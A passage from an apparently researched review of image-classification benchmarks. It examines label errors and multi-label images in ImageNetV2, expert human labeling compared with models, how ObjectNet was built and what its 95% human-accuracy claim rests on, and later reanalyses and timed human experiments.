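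Volkov and colleagues reach a less favourable view of ImageNetV2 by a different route. They took the 6,801 images on which GPT-5.4 and another model, SigLIP2-g, gave the same answer. This shared answer differed from the stored label in 11.15% of cases. On original images where the two models agreed, their shared answer was wrong in only 4.74% of cases. The team attributes the difference to label errors:

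(11.15% − 4.74%) × 6,801 ≈ 436 images.

They call this a lower bound and conclude that newer test sets have inherited and amplified ImageNet's errors. However, they scored the original ImageNet images against their corrected labels, which allow several correct answers per image, and the ImageNetV2 images against the single stored label. If both models answer "desk" and the stored label is "screen", the image counts towards the 436 even when both objects are plainly visible. The 436 therefore include both wrong labels and incomplete ones, and the figure can't show that ImageNetV2's labels are worse than ImageNet's were before they were corrected.

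There is better evidence that images with several correct labels are more common in ImageNetV2 than in the original set, but the size of the difference is uncertain. In *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption*, Anzaku and colleagues compare 48% for ImageNetV2 with 16% for the original images. The first figure comes from the key with 20 suggestions per image and the second from ReaL, which left half of the images unreviewed, so much of this gap probably comes from the different procedures. Shankar and colleagues applied the same procedure to 1,000 images from each set and found several correct labels in 34.4% of the new images and 30.0% of the original ones. With samples of this size, the 4.4-point difference has a margin of error of about 4 points.

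### How much of the drop this explains

Anzaku and colleagues scored their 315 models in three ways. One used the stored labels, and the models' accuracy was about 6 to 14 points lower on ImageNetV2 than on the original ImageNet set. Another accepted any correct label, and the gap ranged from 0 to 11 points and was less than one point for 78 models.

Their third measure also tests whether a model can find all of the labels. For an image with k correct labels, it compares the model's k highest-ranked classes with those labels. It then averages the results so that each group of images with the same number of labels has equal weight. The gap shrinks to between 0 and 6 points, but this gap is hard to compare with the others because the few images with five labels count as much as the thousands with one.

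The paper concludes that the models do at least as well on ImageNetV2 as on the original images. Its results don't fully support this, since they include gaps of up to 11 points when any correct label counts. Anzaku and colleagues themselves note that a difference remains between images with the same number of labels. The more generous answer key for ImageNetV2 also raises the models' scores on that set, which makes the gap look smaller. Omitting 3,163 original images without a ReaL label may make it look larger, if those images were unusually hard.

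The expert key avoids most of this because it treats both sets alike. The models still lose five to eight points under this key, compared with the 11 to 14 points that Recht and colleagues reported with stored labels. Accepting every correct label therefore seems to remove about half of the drop. This estimate is rough, partly because the two studies did not test the same models. Anzaku and colleagues also point out that Shankar and colleagues do not say which version of ImageNetV2 they used. If some images came from an easier version, the drop would have been smaller under any scoring.

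The increase in multi-label images can't easily explain a fall of about six points by itself. If a viewer recognises everything and chooses at random between two correct labels, a 4.4-point rise in the share of such images lowers the viewer's top-1 accuracy by 2.2 points. The stored label may also name the main object less often in the new set, or the difference between the two studies may have other causes. Either way, the models' accuracy still drops by several points when every correct answer counts.

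### Tests made from images that models get wrong

Accurate labels matter even more when researchers choose images because models fail on them, usually to make a harder test once models score almost perfectly on the old one. A model is also marked wrong when it gives the right answer for a mislabeled image, so this method will repeatedly select such images.

*Hard or Mislabeled?* measured how often this happens. Guo ran 66 classifiers trained with ImageNet labels on both image sets, then looked up the corrected labels for the images they got wrong.

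| Images kept | Wrong labels, original set | Wrong labels, ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 11.1% | 11.9% |
| Those that one ResNet-50 gets wrong | 28% | 27% |
| Those that at least 50 of the 66 models get wrong | 42% | 43% |
| Those that all 66 models get wrong | 61% | 67% |

The last row covers 726 ImageNetV2 images, of which about 484 have a wrong label. The whole set has roughly 1,190 wrong labels, so the filter kept 41% of the mislabelled images. It kept only about 242 of the 8,810 correctly labelled images, or 3%, so a mislabelled image was about 15 times as likely to pass as a correctly labelled one.

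The figure of 67% may be somewhat too high. The key for ImageNetV2 relied on 20 suggestions from one model, and annotators could not tick the stored label if it was not among them. This is most likely on the images that models get wrong. Guo also used two AI models as judges, and they put the share of wrong labels among the 726 images at 53%. However, they missed about a third of the known errors in a check on similar images from the original set. The work is also a preprint by a single author who has not yet released the code and data. Still, the result for the original set used a different key and is nearly as high, so it is fairly safe to say that more than half of the images that every classifier misses have a wrong label.

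Most of the others are also unsuitable for a hard test. In the original set, another 26% of the images that all 66 models missed have a correct label but show several labelled objects. Only 11% show a single, correctly labelled object that no model could name. For 71% of the images, at least one of the 66 models had named something that was in the picture.

The models score 0% on the 726 ImageNetV2 images because the images were chosen for the models' mistakes. A person who named every object correctly would match the stored label on at most a third of them, which would make people look inaccurate but still much better than the models. Correcting the labels would raise both scores, but the comparison would still favour people, because the images weren't also chosen for people's mistakes. Experiments that choose an object's pose because a model failed on it favour people in the same way, although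 the experimenter at least knows what the object is.

Careful checking can limit the number of wrong labels in such a test. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified and that people then selected for a clear view of a single object. Guo had one annotator check 200 of these images without seeing any model's answer. The annotator could decide on 140 and found a wrong label in 10% of them, about the same rate as in ImageNet. Wrong labels are more common in ImageNet-Hard, which consists of images that another model misclassified in all of 324 differently zoomed crops. Of its images that come from ImageNet, 32% have no correct answer in the benchmark's key.

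Correcting the labels does not necessarily make such a test much easier. On the ImageNet-Hard images that contain a listed class, the accuracy of Guo's best model rose only from 64.3% to 65.3% when he accepted just the classes that ReImageNet's annotators had found. The model gained points where its correct answers had been marked wrong, but lost nearly as many where its answers had matched labels for things not in the picture.

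## Testing trained experts on ImageNet and ImageNetV2

Shankar and colleagues had one answer key for both image sets, so they could test people and models on the same photographs and score them by the same rule. Their experiment ran from November 2018 to January 2020, including 28 days for the human test.

### Five labelers and their training

Five of the study's six authors, referred to as Humans A to E, took the test. Shankar and colleagues explain that they would have struggled to persuade outsiders to learn 1,000 classes and then label thousands of images.

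Humans A, B and C had made the first version of the answer key, so they had seen every test image with its labels. They then did not look at the images for six months. Humans D and E had never seen the test images.

Training began in October 2019 and lasted about two months. All five practised on 3,000 photographs from the ImageNet validation set, none of which appeared in the test. They did not practise on ImageNetV2, so, like the models, they learned from photographs in the original collection and were then tested on new ones.

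The team designed the training around the problems that Russakovsky and colleagues had seen in their two labelers in 2014:

- **Fine distinctions.** The labelers did exercises on a single group of animals, such as terriers, monkeys, insects, or marmots and beavers, and learned after each answer whether it was right. They went through each other's answers together. For dogs they used material from the American Kennel Club, and a dog show judge with 20 years of experience helped with the hardest photographs.
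- **Classes they did not know existed.** The labelers could search for a class by name or browse a map of the classes that followed WordNet's hierarchy.
- **Too few examples.** They had 100 training photographs of each class at hand, compared with 13 in 2014.

They also wrote a 400-page guide with entries for 431 classes, which lists the features that separate each class from similar ones.

### The test and the final review

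The team drew 1,000 images from the validation set and 1,000 from ImageNetV2, balanced across the classes, and shuffled them together, so labelers couldn't tell from the order which set an image came from. During the test, labelers could use only the guide and the 100 example photographs per class.

The experts spent a median of 26 seconds on an image, though some images took up to 40 minutes. The median time for the whole task was 36 hours, or about 65 seconds per image, so the slower half of the images must have taken most of the time.

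After the test, all five labelers reviewed the answers to the 2,000 images, because the existing answer key contained only classes that models had proposed. They judged both human and model answers for every image and weren't allowed to look up their own. They left the labels of 1,320 images unchanged, added labels to 531 and modified those of 239 (the last two groups overlap). They made these changes because they now knew the fine distinctions much better than when they made the first key.

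Researchers can get the key for the original images through TensorFlow, a software library. The scoring method in its documentation leaves out problematic images, such as drawings, heavily edited photographs and images whose stored label is wrong or unclear. It accepts an answer if the experts could not agree on it, and averages accuracy over classes. The percentages Shankar and colleagues report suggest that about 980 of the 1,000 images in each set counted.

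### Accuracy on the two sets

| | Original images | ImageNetV2 | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% | 8.4 |
| AdvProp | 93.6% | 88.3% | 5.3 |
| FixRes | 95.5% | 89.6% | 5.9 |
| Human A | 91.9% | 91.1% | 0.8 |
| Human B | 94.7% | 93.9% | 0.8 |
| Human C | 96.2% | 96.7% | −0.5 |
| Human D | 95.7% | 94.8% | 0.9 |
| Human E | 97.3% | 96.5% | 0.7 |

These are multi-label accuracies. Over all 72 models, accepting every correct label raised accuracy on the original images by a median of 8.9 points. (Two of the drops differ by 0.1 from the difference between the accuracies shown, presumably because of rounding.)

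The five people lost about half a percentage point on average, and Human C did slightly better on the new images. With 1,000 images per set, none of the human drops is distinguishable from zero. All the models lost between five and eight points. FixRes was the most accurate model on both sets, but even after initial training on a billion Instagram photographs, it lost slightly more than AdvProp.

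Humans C, D and E beat the best model on both sets, though their lead on the original images was small. Shankar and colleagues compared Human E with FixRes using McNemar's test, which counts only the images that one got right and the other got wrong, and found p = 0.037. This p-value overstates the evidence, since they chose the best of five people after seeing the scores. The human lead was much clearer on ImageNetV2. Even Human B, who was 0.8 points behind FixRes on the original images, was 4.3 points ahead on the new ones (p = 0.0002).

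Shankar and colleagues conclude that a classifier can be equally accurate on both sets, because people are. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) adopts this as a standard for models. Citing the human result, it assumes that an ideal robust classifier has no substantial gap in accuracy between two test sets if people have thoroughly checked the labels of both. The five labelers don't have to be representative of people in general to show that such a classifier is possible, but their scores must not have been raised by anything that helped only on ImageNetV2.

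### Dogs, objects and quick answers

The study also reports accuracy for three groups of images: those outside the 118 dog breeds, those from the 590 object classes, and those on which the labelers spent a median of at most 60 seconds. Each cell below gives the percentage accuracy on the original images, then on ImageNetV2.

| | Without dogs | Objects only | Labelled quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.9 → 76.8 | 82.5 → 72.8 | 86.8 → 79.6 |
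| AdvProp | 94.1 → 89.3 | 92.3 → 86.7 | 94.9 → 91.3 |
| FixRes | 96.0 → 90.1 | 95.0 → 89.1 | 96.2 → 92.3 |
| Human A | 94.2 → 93.4 | 97.0 → 96.7 | 97.6 → 97.5 |
| Human B | 96.9 → 96.0 | 98.3 → 97.8 | 98.5 → 98.5 |
| Human C | 98.4 → 98.6 | 99.1 → 99.8 | 99.1 → 99.7 |
| Human D | 97.3 → 96.6 | 98.8 → 98.4 | 99.3 → 98.3 |
| Human E | 98.7 → 97.3 | 98.8 → 97.0 | 99.5 → 98.6 |
| Average of the five people | 97.1 → 96.4 | 98.4 → 97.9 | 98.8 → 98.5 |

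Dogs were hard for the labelers despite their training. When the 118 dog classes were removed, average human accuracy rose by about two points on both sets, while FixRes gained only half a point. To check whether removing any 118 classes would have the same effect, the team picked 882 classes at random 1,000 times. Human accuracy never changed as much as it did when the dogs were removed.

The two tables give rough estimates of accuracy on dogs alone. The people got about 80% of the dogs right in the original set and 81% in ImageNetV2, while FixRes got about 92% and 86%. These figures are imprecise because each set has only about 118 dog images, but they suggest that people can be much less accurate than a model and still lose less accuracy when the images change.

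The people were clearly better on objects. They averaged 98.4% on the original images and 97.9% on the new ones, and Human C got only about one of the new object images wrong. FixRes was slightly less accurate on objects than on the full set. Human E's accuracy on objects fell by 1.8 points from the original images to the new ones, a difference of only about ten photographs, while all five people stayed within one point on the full set.

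The abstract of the study by Shankar and colleagues gives the human lead over the best model on objects, but the figures differ between published versions. In the full paper, human accuracy is 4% higher on the original images and 11% higher on ImageNetV2. The version in the conference proceedings gives 4% and 10%. Both pairs of figures apparently refer to Human C, who leads FixRes by 4.1 and 10.7 points in the table. The average person's lead is smaller, at 3.4 and 8.8 points. An earlier summary, on the page for the team's talk at the machine learning conference ICML (2020), also gives the number of re-annotated images as 30,000 instead of about 40,000.

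The images that people labelled quickly were easier for models too. FixRes lost 3.9 points on them, compared with 5.9 overall. For the slower images, a rough calculation like the one for dogs puts human accuracy at about 83% on the original set and 84% on ImageNetV2, and FixRes's at about 93% and 82%. Much of the model's drop therefore comes from images that people also took longer to label.

In the original set, 756 images (77%) took at most a minute, compared with 714 (73%) in ImageNetV2. This difference is about as large as its margin of error. If it is real, the new images are a little harder for people too, as Engstrom and colleagues' votes suggest, but the labelers made up for this by taking more time, so their accuracies don't show it.

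### Images that nobody got right

All five people missed the same ten images, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 models missed the same 27 images, 19 from object classes and 8 from classes of animals or other organisms. Only two images, both of dogs, appear in both sets, so at least one person correctly classified each of the other 25 images that the models missed. The study prints four of these, and their correct answers are a cup, a yawl (a kind of sailing boat), a nail and a spotlight.

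The 72 models have more shared failures than the five people, even though at least one success on each image should be more likely in a larger group. The networks evidently make similar mistakes.

Images that every model misses often have a wrong stored label, so these 27 should be interpreted with some caution. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, 66 classifiers all failed on 3.8% of the original images and 7.3% of ImageNetV2 when the stored label was the only correct answer. At those rates, the 2,000 images in the human test would include about 110 that every model missed, but under the expert answer key there are only 27. The two studies used different models and perhaps different versions of ImageNetV2, but the comparison suggests that the expert review fixed most of the cases where correct answers had been counted as wrong.

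### Whether the labelers had an unfair advantage

Humans A, B and C might have remembered some test images from making the answer key. But they had seen images from both sets, so memory should have raised both scores and had less effect on the drop between them. Humans D and E are a better check because they had not seen the images before. Their accuracy fell by 0.9 and 0.7 points, about as much as A's and B's, and they were more accurate than the best model on both sets.

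A subtler problem is that at least three of the five labelers had worked on ImageNetV2, since four of the study's six authors had built it. Recht and colleagues removed unclear photographs only from ImageNetV2. This may have made the set unusually easy for people who see things as its makers do, but it also raised a standard network's accuracy. D and E cannot have helped remove the photographs, since they had not seen the test images.

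The labelers also decided which answers were correct. Hiding their own answers from them prevents deliberate favouritism, but all five had trained together and written the same guide. If the guide is wrong about a breed of dog, their answers and the key will contain the same mistake, and a model that names the right breed will be marked wrong. This should matter mostly for animals, since there is less to dispute about objects. The gap remains on objects alone, where accuracy fell from ImageNet to ImageNetV2 by about half a percentage point on average for the labelers and by five to ten for the models.

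In *When does dough become a bagel?*, a panel of five later reviewed the mistakes of newer models and corrected the answer key where necessary. With the corrected key, Human E's accuracy on the original 1,000 images rose from 97.3% to 97.4%. This review was not fully independent, because the panel used the earlier team's guide and one of the earlier authors worked on the paper. It also did not cover the human answers on ImageNetV2.

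The same paper raises the concern that the key may underrate models whose answers weren't reviewed. Its panel looked at 221 previously unreviewed answers from a new model and decided that in 140 cases the answer was correct or the original label was wrong. Shankar and colleagues built their first key from models published between 2012 and 2018, but AdvProp and FixRes date from 2019. They say they reviewed every model's predictions individually, but if they missed some from the two newer networks, those networks' scores are too low, probably more so on ImageNetV2, where they gave more answers that the key marks as wrong. ResNet-50 is several years older and has the largest drop of the three, so missing reviews can't be the main reason models lose accuracy.

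### Reference material and unlimited time

The labelers could compare a photograph with 100 examples of each class they were considering, consult the guide and think for as long as they wanted, while a model produces its answer in a single pass. But the models had the advantage of having learned from at least ImageNet's whole training set, so it is hard to say what an equal amount of help would be.

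The size of the drop depends more on whether the examples and practice helped equally on both sets. The example photographs came from ImageNet's training set and the practice images from its validation set. If the labelers picked up habits specific to that collection, their accuracy should have risen more on the original images than on ImageNetV2, making the human drop larger.

The lack of time pressure could instead have hidden a drop in accuracy. A patient person may spend another minute on a slightly blurred or cluttered photograph and still label it correctly, while a hurried person would get it wrong. People were almost equally accurate on both sets for the images labelled quickly, but this doesn't settle the question. The team selected those images because people had found them easy, and a minute is still a long time to look at a photograph. The experiment therefore shows that careful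 people with good references lose little accuracy on ImageNetV2, but not how much they would lose at a glance.

### Which version of ImageNetV2 the people saw

Anzaku and colleagues noted that the study does not specify which version of ImageNetV2 the people saw. The first answer key covered 20,683 images from all three versions, so the 1,000 test images may have come from this mixture. If so, they were easier on average than the images in MatchedFrequency, the usual version.

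People and models labelled the same images, so this does not make the comparison unfair, but it may have made the shift milder than the one usually associated with ImageNetV2. The models' drop would probably be larger on MatchedFrequency alone, and perhaps the people's would be too.

### Newer models and less trained people

In 2020 the best person was still slightly ahead of the best model on the original images. That was no longer true two years later. On the corrected key, *When does dough become a bagel?* reports these accuracies for Human E and two large networks of 2022:

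| | All classes | Organisms | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human E | 97.4% | 95.4% | 99.0% |
| ViT-3B | 97.8% | 97.4% | 98.1% |
| Greedy Soups | 98.6% | 98.4% | 98.8% |

The person kept a narrow lead on objects, but these figures cover only the original images. For ImageNetV2, the paper gives a partial result. ViT-3B made just over 900 apparent errors on the images that had expert labels. The panel checked 100 of these and found that 47 were correct answers or had problematic labels. At that rate, roughly 480 of the errors were real. If the model was tested on all 20,683 annotated images, its error rate was about 2.3%, almost the same as its 2.1% on the original set. If it was tested on only the 10,000 images of MatchedFrequency, the rate was about 4.8%. Its accuracy would then have dropped by well under one point in the first case or nearly three in the second, and either drop is smaller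 than that of any model in the 2020 study. The finding that every model loses at least five points applies only to the networks of that time.

Shankar and colleagues left open whether less trained people would also keep their accuracy. They expected such people to score lower overall, but thought that a similarly small drop would show that robustness is a more stable human trait than accuracy. Their five labelers fit this idea to some extent. The labelers' accuracies on the original images spanned more than five points, but their drops differed by at most a point and a half. However, all five had the same training, and someone who doesn't know the classes or has little patience may have more trouble with slightly unclear photographs.

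No later study appears to have tested untrained people on ImageNetV2. The annotators who relabelled it for Anzaku et al. had varying experience with ImageNet, but their work gives no accuracy score.

*Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) also trained its participants, four annotators, before testing them on ImageNet-A-Plus. This set is derived from ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. The annotators studied 600 training images, three from each of 200 classes, and had to reach at least 90% top-1 accuracy on 200 ordinary validation images before the test. They could look at the training images again during the test. The paper concludes that networks still needed to improve greatly to match people on this set. The choice of images favoured the people, as it does in any test made from a model's mistakes.

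## How ObjectNet was built and what its human accuracy figure means

ImageNetV2 was meant to contain new photographs as similar as possible to ImageNet's. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), a team from MIT and IBM, designed *ObjectNet* to differ from ImageNet in three ways. People who post photographs online tend to show an object in its usual place, the right way up and from a familiar side, and a network can score well by learning these habits. For example, a saucepan is easier to identify if it nearly always appears in a kitchen. The team therefore paid people to photograph objects in randomly chosen rooms, positions and camera angles.

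### How workers took the photographs

The team began with 420 common household objects. They dropped 55 for reasons such as being hard to move (beds), unsafe to handle (fire alarms) or easy to misunderstand (people disagreed about what an armband is). They dropped another 52, such as golf clubs, because they were too rare in people's homes. That left 313 classes.

Workers on Mechanical Turk took the photographs at home with their phones, in five steps:

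1. The worker saw ten kinds of object and picked one that was in the house, or asked for ten others. Less common objects came up more often, which kept the classes similar in size.
2. A description of one to four words named the object. There was no example picture, because it would have steered workers towards objects that looked like the example. (Forks and spoons were exceptions and had rough sketches.)
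3. The screen showed a rectangular block with labels on its faces, such as the front and top of a chair. An animation turned the block from its usual position to one of 50 rotations. A second animation showed whether to photograph the object from above, from the side or at 45 degrees.
4. The worker took the object to a kitchen, living room, bedroom or bathroom, turned it to match the block, which stayed visible over the camera image, and took the picture. Some workers held the object in position and others propped it up.
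5. The worker confirmed that the picture showed the right kind of object and was not too blurry.

Workers matched the rotation to within about 20 degrees. Four rooms, three viewpoints and 50 rotations give 600 combinations, but each class has only about 160 photographs, so it covers at most about a quarter of them.

The team collected 95,824 photographs from 5,982 workers, checked each one by hand and kept 50,000. In 23% of the pictures, the worker had photographed a screen instead of a real object. Another 20% came from places where many workers shared the same rooms, and 10% had the wrong background, a face or private information. (Some pictures had more than one of these problems.)

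Each ObjectNet photograph is labelled with the object that a worker was asked to photograph, whereas ImageNet's labels depend on crowd workers recognising the object. The people who checked ObjectNet's photographs rejected only clear violations, so that they would not remove pictures merely for being hard to recognise. Removing such pictures would inflate human accuracy.

The random choices don't control everything. One reviewer quoted on the NeurIPS conference page for *ObjectNet* (2019) objected that the team had not varied clutter or occlusion systematically, and that holding objects in odd positions introduces its own bias. The dataset also contains only indoor objects that a person can safely pick up and turn.

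ObjectNet has no training set, and its licence forbids using the images to adjust any model. Each image has a thin red border so that others can notice if the photographs end up in training data. Testers remove the border before running a model. The paper says the border is one pixel wide, but it is two pixels wide in the files, according to Hugging Face's *ObjectNet*, the page for a copy of the dataset.

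### How much accuracy the models lost

Barbu and colleagues tested six networks that had learned from ImageNet, from AlexNet (2012) to PNASNet (2018). They used only the 113 ObjectNet classes that also exist in ImageNet, and compared the results with the same networks' accuracy on those classes in ImageNet. Accuracy dropped by 40 to 45 percentage points, in both top-1 and top-5. PNASNet had lost about 11 points in top-1 accuracy on ImageNetV2. Newer networks did better on both sets, but the gap between the sets did not close. (Current models score far higher on ObjectNet.)

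To see what caused the drop, the team examined the results of one network, ResNet-152, separately for each room, rotation and viewpoint. They ranked the settings from best to worst within each class, then averaged over the classes. Accuracy in the best and worst settings differed by about 15 points for background, 20 for rotation and 15 for viewpoint. Barbu and colleagues conclude that the three controls explain much of the drop, and report that accuracy mostly returns to ImageNet levels if only the better settings count.

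This is weaker evidence than it seems, because ranking the settings by accuracy before comparing them produces a gap even if the settings make no difference. The shared classes have about 164 photographs each, or 41 per room. Suppose ResNet-152's true accuracy on a class were 29%, its overall score, in every room and from every viewpoint. Chance alone would then put the best of the four rooms about 14 points ahead of the worst, and the best of the three viewpoints about 10 points ahead. If the team ranked and averaged the same results, as their description suggests, much of the gap for background and viewpoint could be noise. Choosing the better settings after seeing the scores has the same weakness. The total drop is much too large to be chance, but the paper doesn't reliably show how much of it comes from each of the three controls.

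Barbu and colleagues also made one exception to their rule against training on ObjectNet. They retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on some of the images and tested the network on others.

| Training images per class | Top-1 accuracy, 113 shared classes | Top-1 accuracy, all 313 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | – |
| 8 | 39% | 23% |
| 16 | 45% | 28% |
| 64 | 50% | 31% |

Training on eight images per class raised accuracy by about 37 points on average on 11 other datasets, compared with ten points on ObjectNet. The team takes this as a sign that the difficulty comes from the controls and not from a quirk of the photographs that a network could quickly learn. However, they retrained only the last layer, which combines features that earlier layers have already extracted. If those features change when an object lies on its side, retraining the last layer can do little to correct for it.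 Retraining the whole network might have raised accuracy more.

### Matching ObjectNet's names to ImageNet's

To score an ImageNet-trained network on ObjectNet, researchers need a table of which ImageNet names count as correct for each ObjectNet class, because the two datasets divide objects into classes differently. ImageNet has folding chairs and rocking chairs but no general class for chairs, while ObjectNet has a single class "chair". An ordinary kitchen chair is therefore easy to label with ObjectNet's classes but awkward to label with ImageNet's.

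In *ObjectNet Dataset*, a reanalysis of the 2019 results, Borji (2020) counted 18,574 photographs in the 113 classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, or 37% of ObjectNet. His public code, *ObjectNet Reanalysis and Annotations* (2020), reads a file that lists the matching ImageNet names for each shared class, and marks a prediction as correct if it is among the names listed for the object's class. A prediction can be any of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, including about 800 with no counterpart in ObjectNet.

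Poor matches between ImageNet and ObjectNet class names probably lower the models' scores somewhat, but they can't explain the whole drop. A network with a retrained last layer predicts ObjectNet's classes directly, so it doesn't need the table to match names. After training on 64 images per class, ResNet-152 still classified only half of the photographs correctly.

### Where the 95% figure comes from

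Papers that compare models with people on ObjectNet often give human accuracy as about 95%. The figure comes from a sentence in the discussion at the end of the 2019 paper. Seven annotators named the objects in a scene in free text and were right about 95% of the time. Barbu and colleagues call these results preliminary and say they plan to study more carefully what makes objects hard for people. They add that the images people consistently got wrong showed either unusual examples of an object or a viewpoint that hides its shape.

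The main text of the paper has no further details of the test. It does not report:

- who the seven annotators were, or whether they knew the list of classes;
- how many images they saw, how the team chose them, and whether they came from all 313 classes or only the 113 shared ones;
- how long the annotators could look;
- how the team decided whether an answer matched the label;
- how accurate the same people were on ImageNet.

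The precision of the figure depends on the number of images. An accuracy of 95% would have a margin of error of about four percentage points with 100 images, and a little over one with 1,000. Differences between the annotators would add to that uncertainty.

The missing ImageNet score is a bigger problem because, as with the 5.1% error rate from 2014, a single score can't show whether accuracy dropped. The seven annotators could have lost four points, if they would have scored 99% on ImageNet photographs with the same question, or nothing, if they would have scored 95%. Either way, the drop would be a small fraction of the models' drop.

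The figure attracted little scrutiny at first. In the three reviews that NeurIPS published, no reviewer asked about the human test. Barbu and colleagues wrote in a question-and-answer post for their laboratory that models, unlike people, fail badly on ObjectNet, but they gave no number. Borji called the test a pilot study and pointed out that mentioning the objects in a scene differs from recognising one isolated object.

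### Why naming objects freely is a different task

If a worker asked to photograph a mug lays it on its side on a desk, next to a keyboard, the photograph's label is "mug". A person asked which objects are present can write "desk, keyboard, mug", which includes the label. A network that ranks "desk" first gets no credit in top-1 accuracy. Top-5 accuracy is closer to the human task, but one of the five guesses still has to be "mug", and near-synonyms can use up the others.

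Because the annotators could name objects freely, they also didn't have to find the right class among 1,000, a task that caused many of the errors made by the two labelers of 2014. They could write "chair" without deciding which of ImageNet's chair classes was closest.

In other respects, an open-ended question is harder than choosing from a list, because a list reminds people of words they might not think of. Someone may recognise an object from an ObjectNet class such as "bottle stopper", "drying rack for plates" or "squeegee" but call it something else. The score then depends on how strictly answers are matched to labels. Accuracy is higher if "towel" counts for a photograph labelled "dishrag or hand towel" than if only the exact name counts. Since the paper gives no scoring rule, it is impossible to say whether the format helped the annotators overall, though being able to name several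 objects probably had the largest effect, and it worked in their favour.

People are still unlikely to do as badly as the networks of 2018. ResNet-152 scored 29%, 66 points below the human figure of 95%, and a more generous question would have to raise accuracy a great deal to account for that gap. But the gap doesn't measure how much better people are at recognising objects, because the two figures come from different tasks.

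*A Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition* asked 25 undergraduates to classify objects from ObjectNet categories that had been easy, moderately hard and hardest for networks. The students' overall accuracy was similar to the networks', although the networks did much worse on some everyday categories. The students' errors were about as similar to the networks' errors as to one another's. The experiment used only a small selection of categories, so it doesn't refute the 95% figure, but its result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people are near-perfect on ObjectNet whatever the task.

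### What happens when models see only the object

Borji's main criticism was that the networks in the 2019 paper were built to classify a picture with one main object, but ObjectNet gave them cluttered scenes. He drew a box around the labelled object in each of the 18,574 photographs of the shared classes, then ran six networks on the contents of the boxes and, for comparison, on the whole photographs.

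Accuracy was about 20 to 30 points higher on the boxes, and for bananas it rose from 27% to 70%. Borji later presented the reanalysis at the machine learning conference ICLR, in *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification* (2021).

The gain shrinks when the starting point is the original paper. Borji could not obtain the 2019 team's code, and his own networks did worse on whole photographs than theirs had. Compared with the published scores, his results on the boxes recover only about 10 to 15 of the 40 to 45 points, which leaves a gap of roughly 25 to 35. The gap of "at least 15 points" that he also gives is a projection. He assumed that boxes would add as much as 30 points to the 2019 team's higher scores, and subtracted this from the drop:

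45 − 30 = 15 points.

Nobody measured that result, and it is probably too high. If the 2019 team's image processing had already removed some of the difficulty, boxes would raise the team's scores less than they raised Borji's.

Cropping removes other objects that would also be reasonable labels, such as the desk and keyboard around the mug. It shows where the object is and enlarges it, which gives the network more detail to work with. It also removes much of the background, which is one of the three things ObjectNet varies on purpose, so part of the gain comes from undoing the shift that the dataset was built to test. Cropping doesn't change the object's rotation or the viewpoint, and most of the drop in accuracy remains.

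Researchers also disagree about how cluttered the photographs are. Barbu and colleagues say that the objects are mostly central and rarely hidden, and that many backgrounds are fairly plain. Borji thought that ObjectNet's pictures contain more objects than ImageNet's but had not counted them. He also compared cropped ObjectNet objects with whole ImageNet photographs. Many ImageNet photographs also show several listed objects, so cropping them too would probably have raised the ImageNet scores and widened the remaining gap.

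Other objects in the scene made the task harder for the models but not for the human annotators of 2019, who were invited to name everything they saw. The annotators could also look at one object after another, as Borji notes people do in a complex scene, while the networks processed the whole picture at once. A fair test would either show people and models the same cropped object, or show them both the whole scene and accept any object that is there.

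Object detectors, which are designed for cluttered scenes, draw a box around each object they find and name it. Borji (2022), in *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection*, later ran two of them on 5,875 ObjectNet photographs from 29 classes. Their average precision, a score out of 100 that rewards finding objects and penalises false alarms, was 23.9 and 20.3, compared with 51.2 and 49.1 on COCO, the standard benchmark for this task. This suggests that clutter is not the only obstacle, but the size of the fall is uncertain because each ObjectNet photograph had only one marked object. A detector could lose points for correctly finding a second one.

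The makers of ObjectNet do not appear to have answered Borji directly. The closest thing to a reply is an experiment by several of them, described in *How hard are computer vision datasets?* (Mayo, Cummings and colleagues, 2023). They cropped the photographs around the object, showed each one for between 17 milliseconds and ten seconds, and had people choose from 50 class names. They explain that they cropped the photographs because people cannot look around a scene in a fraction of a second, and they acknowledge that cropping also removes clutter.

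### Photographs that people find hard

While drawing his boxes, Borji collected 70 examples that he considered hard for people. In some, motion or lighting changes how the object looks, as with a spinning fan, a hammer with a shadow across it and a printer in dim light. Hands cover much of a sock and a shovel. One pet food container is recognisable only from the writing on it. He describes a tennis racket, a shovel and a tray as extremely difficult. These are one person's impressions, but they fit the two causes of error that Barbu and colleagues name, unusual examples and unhelpful viewpoints.

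Borji also found labels that he considered wrong, including a "pillow", a "skirt" and a "tray". Barbu and colleagues had argued that even hard photographs should be labelled correctly, because workers tended to follow the instructions either almost perfectly or hardly at all. Borji's examples show that some errors remained, but he did not estimate how many.

Several groups of classes are easy to confuse even in a clear photograph. Borji lists bath towels, bed sheets and dishrags; padlocks and combination locks; envelopes and letters; and various kinds of shoes and clothes. A person who writes "lock" or "shoe" has recognised the object, but whether the answer counts as correct depends on the scoring rule. Mayo and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing 50 classes that were as dissimilar as possible and showing everyone the same names. This makes the answers easy to score, but also makes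 the task easier than telling apart all 313 classes.

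## Testing crowd workers on ImageNet and ObjectNet with timed viewing

The 95% figure for ObjectNet came without an ImageNet score from the same annotators, so nobody could use it to calculate how much human accuracy drops from ImageNet to ObjectNet. In 2023, Mayo and colleagues gave the same people the same task on photographs from both datasets, and varied how long each photograph stayed on the screen. They collected 200,382 answers from 2,647 workers on Mechanical Turk.

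### What the workers saw

The team chose 50 classes of household objects that ImageNet and ObjectNet share, such as hammers, lemons and umbrellas. For each class, they took all 50 of its photographs in the ImageNet validation set and 50 from ObjectNet. They cropped every photograph to a square around the object.

The workers first read through the 50 class names. They also matched a credit card to a picture on the screen and took a blind-spot test, which let the software estimate the screen's size and distance and show every image at the same apparent size. Each trial then had four steps:

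1. A cross marked the centre of the screen for half a second.
2. The photograph appeared for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 milliseconds, or for 10 seconds.
3. A mask replaced it for half a second.
4. The worker picked one of the 50 names from a grid, with no time limit, and guessed if unsure. The names changed places every time.

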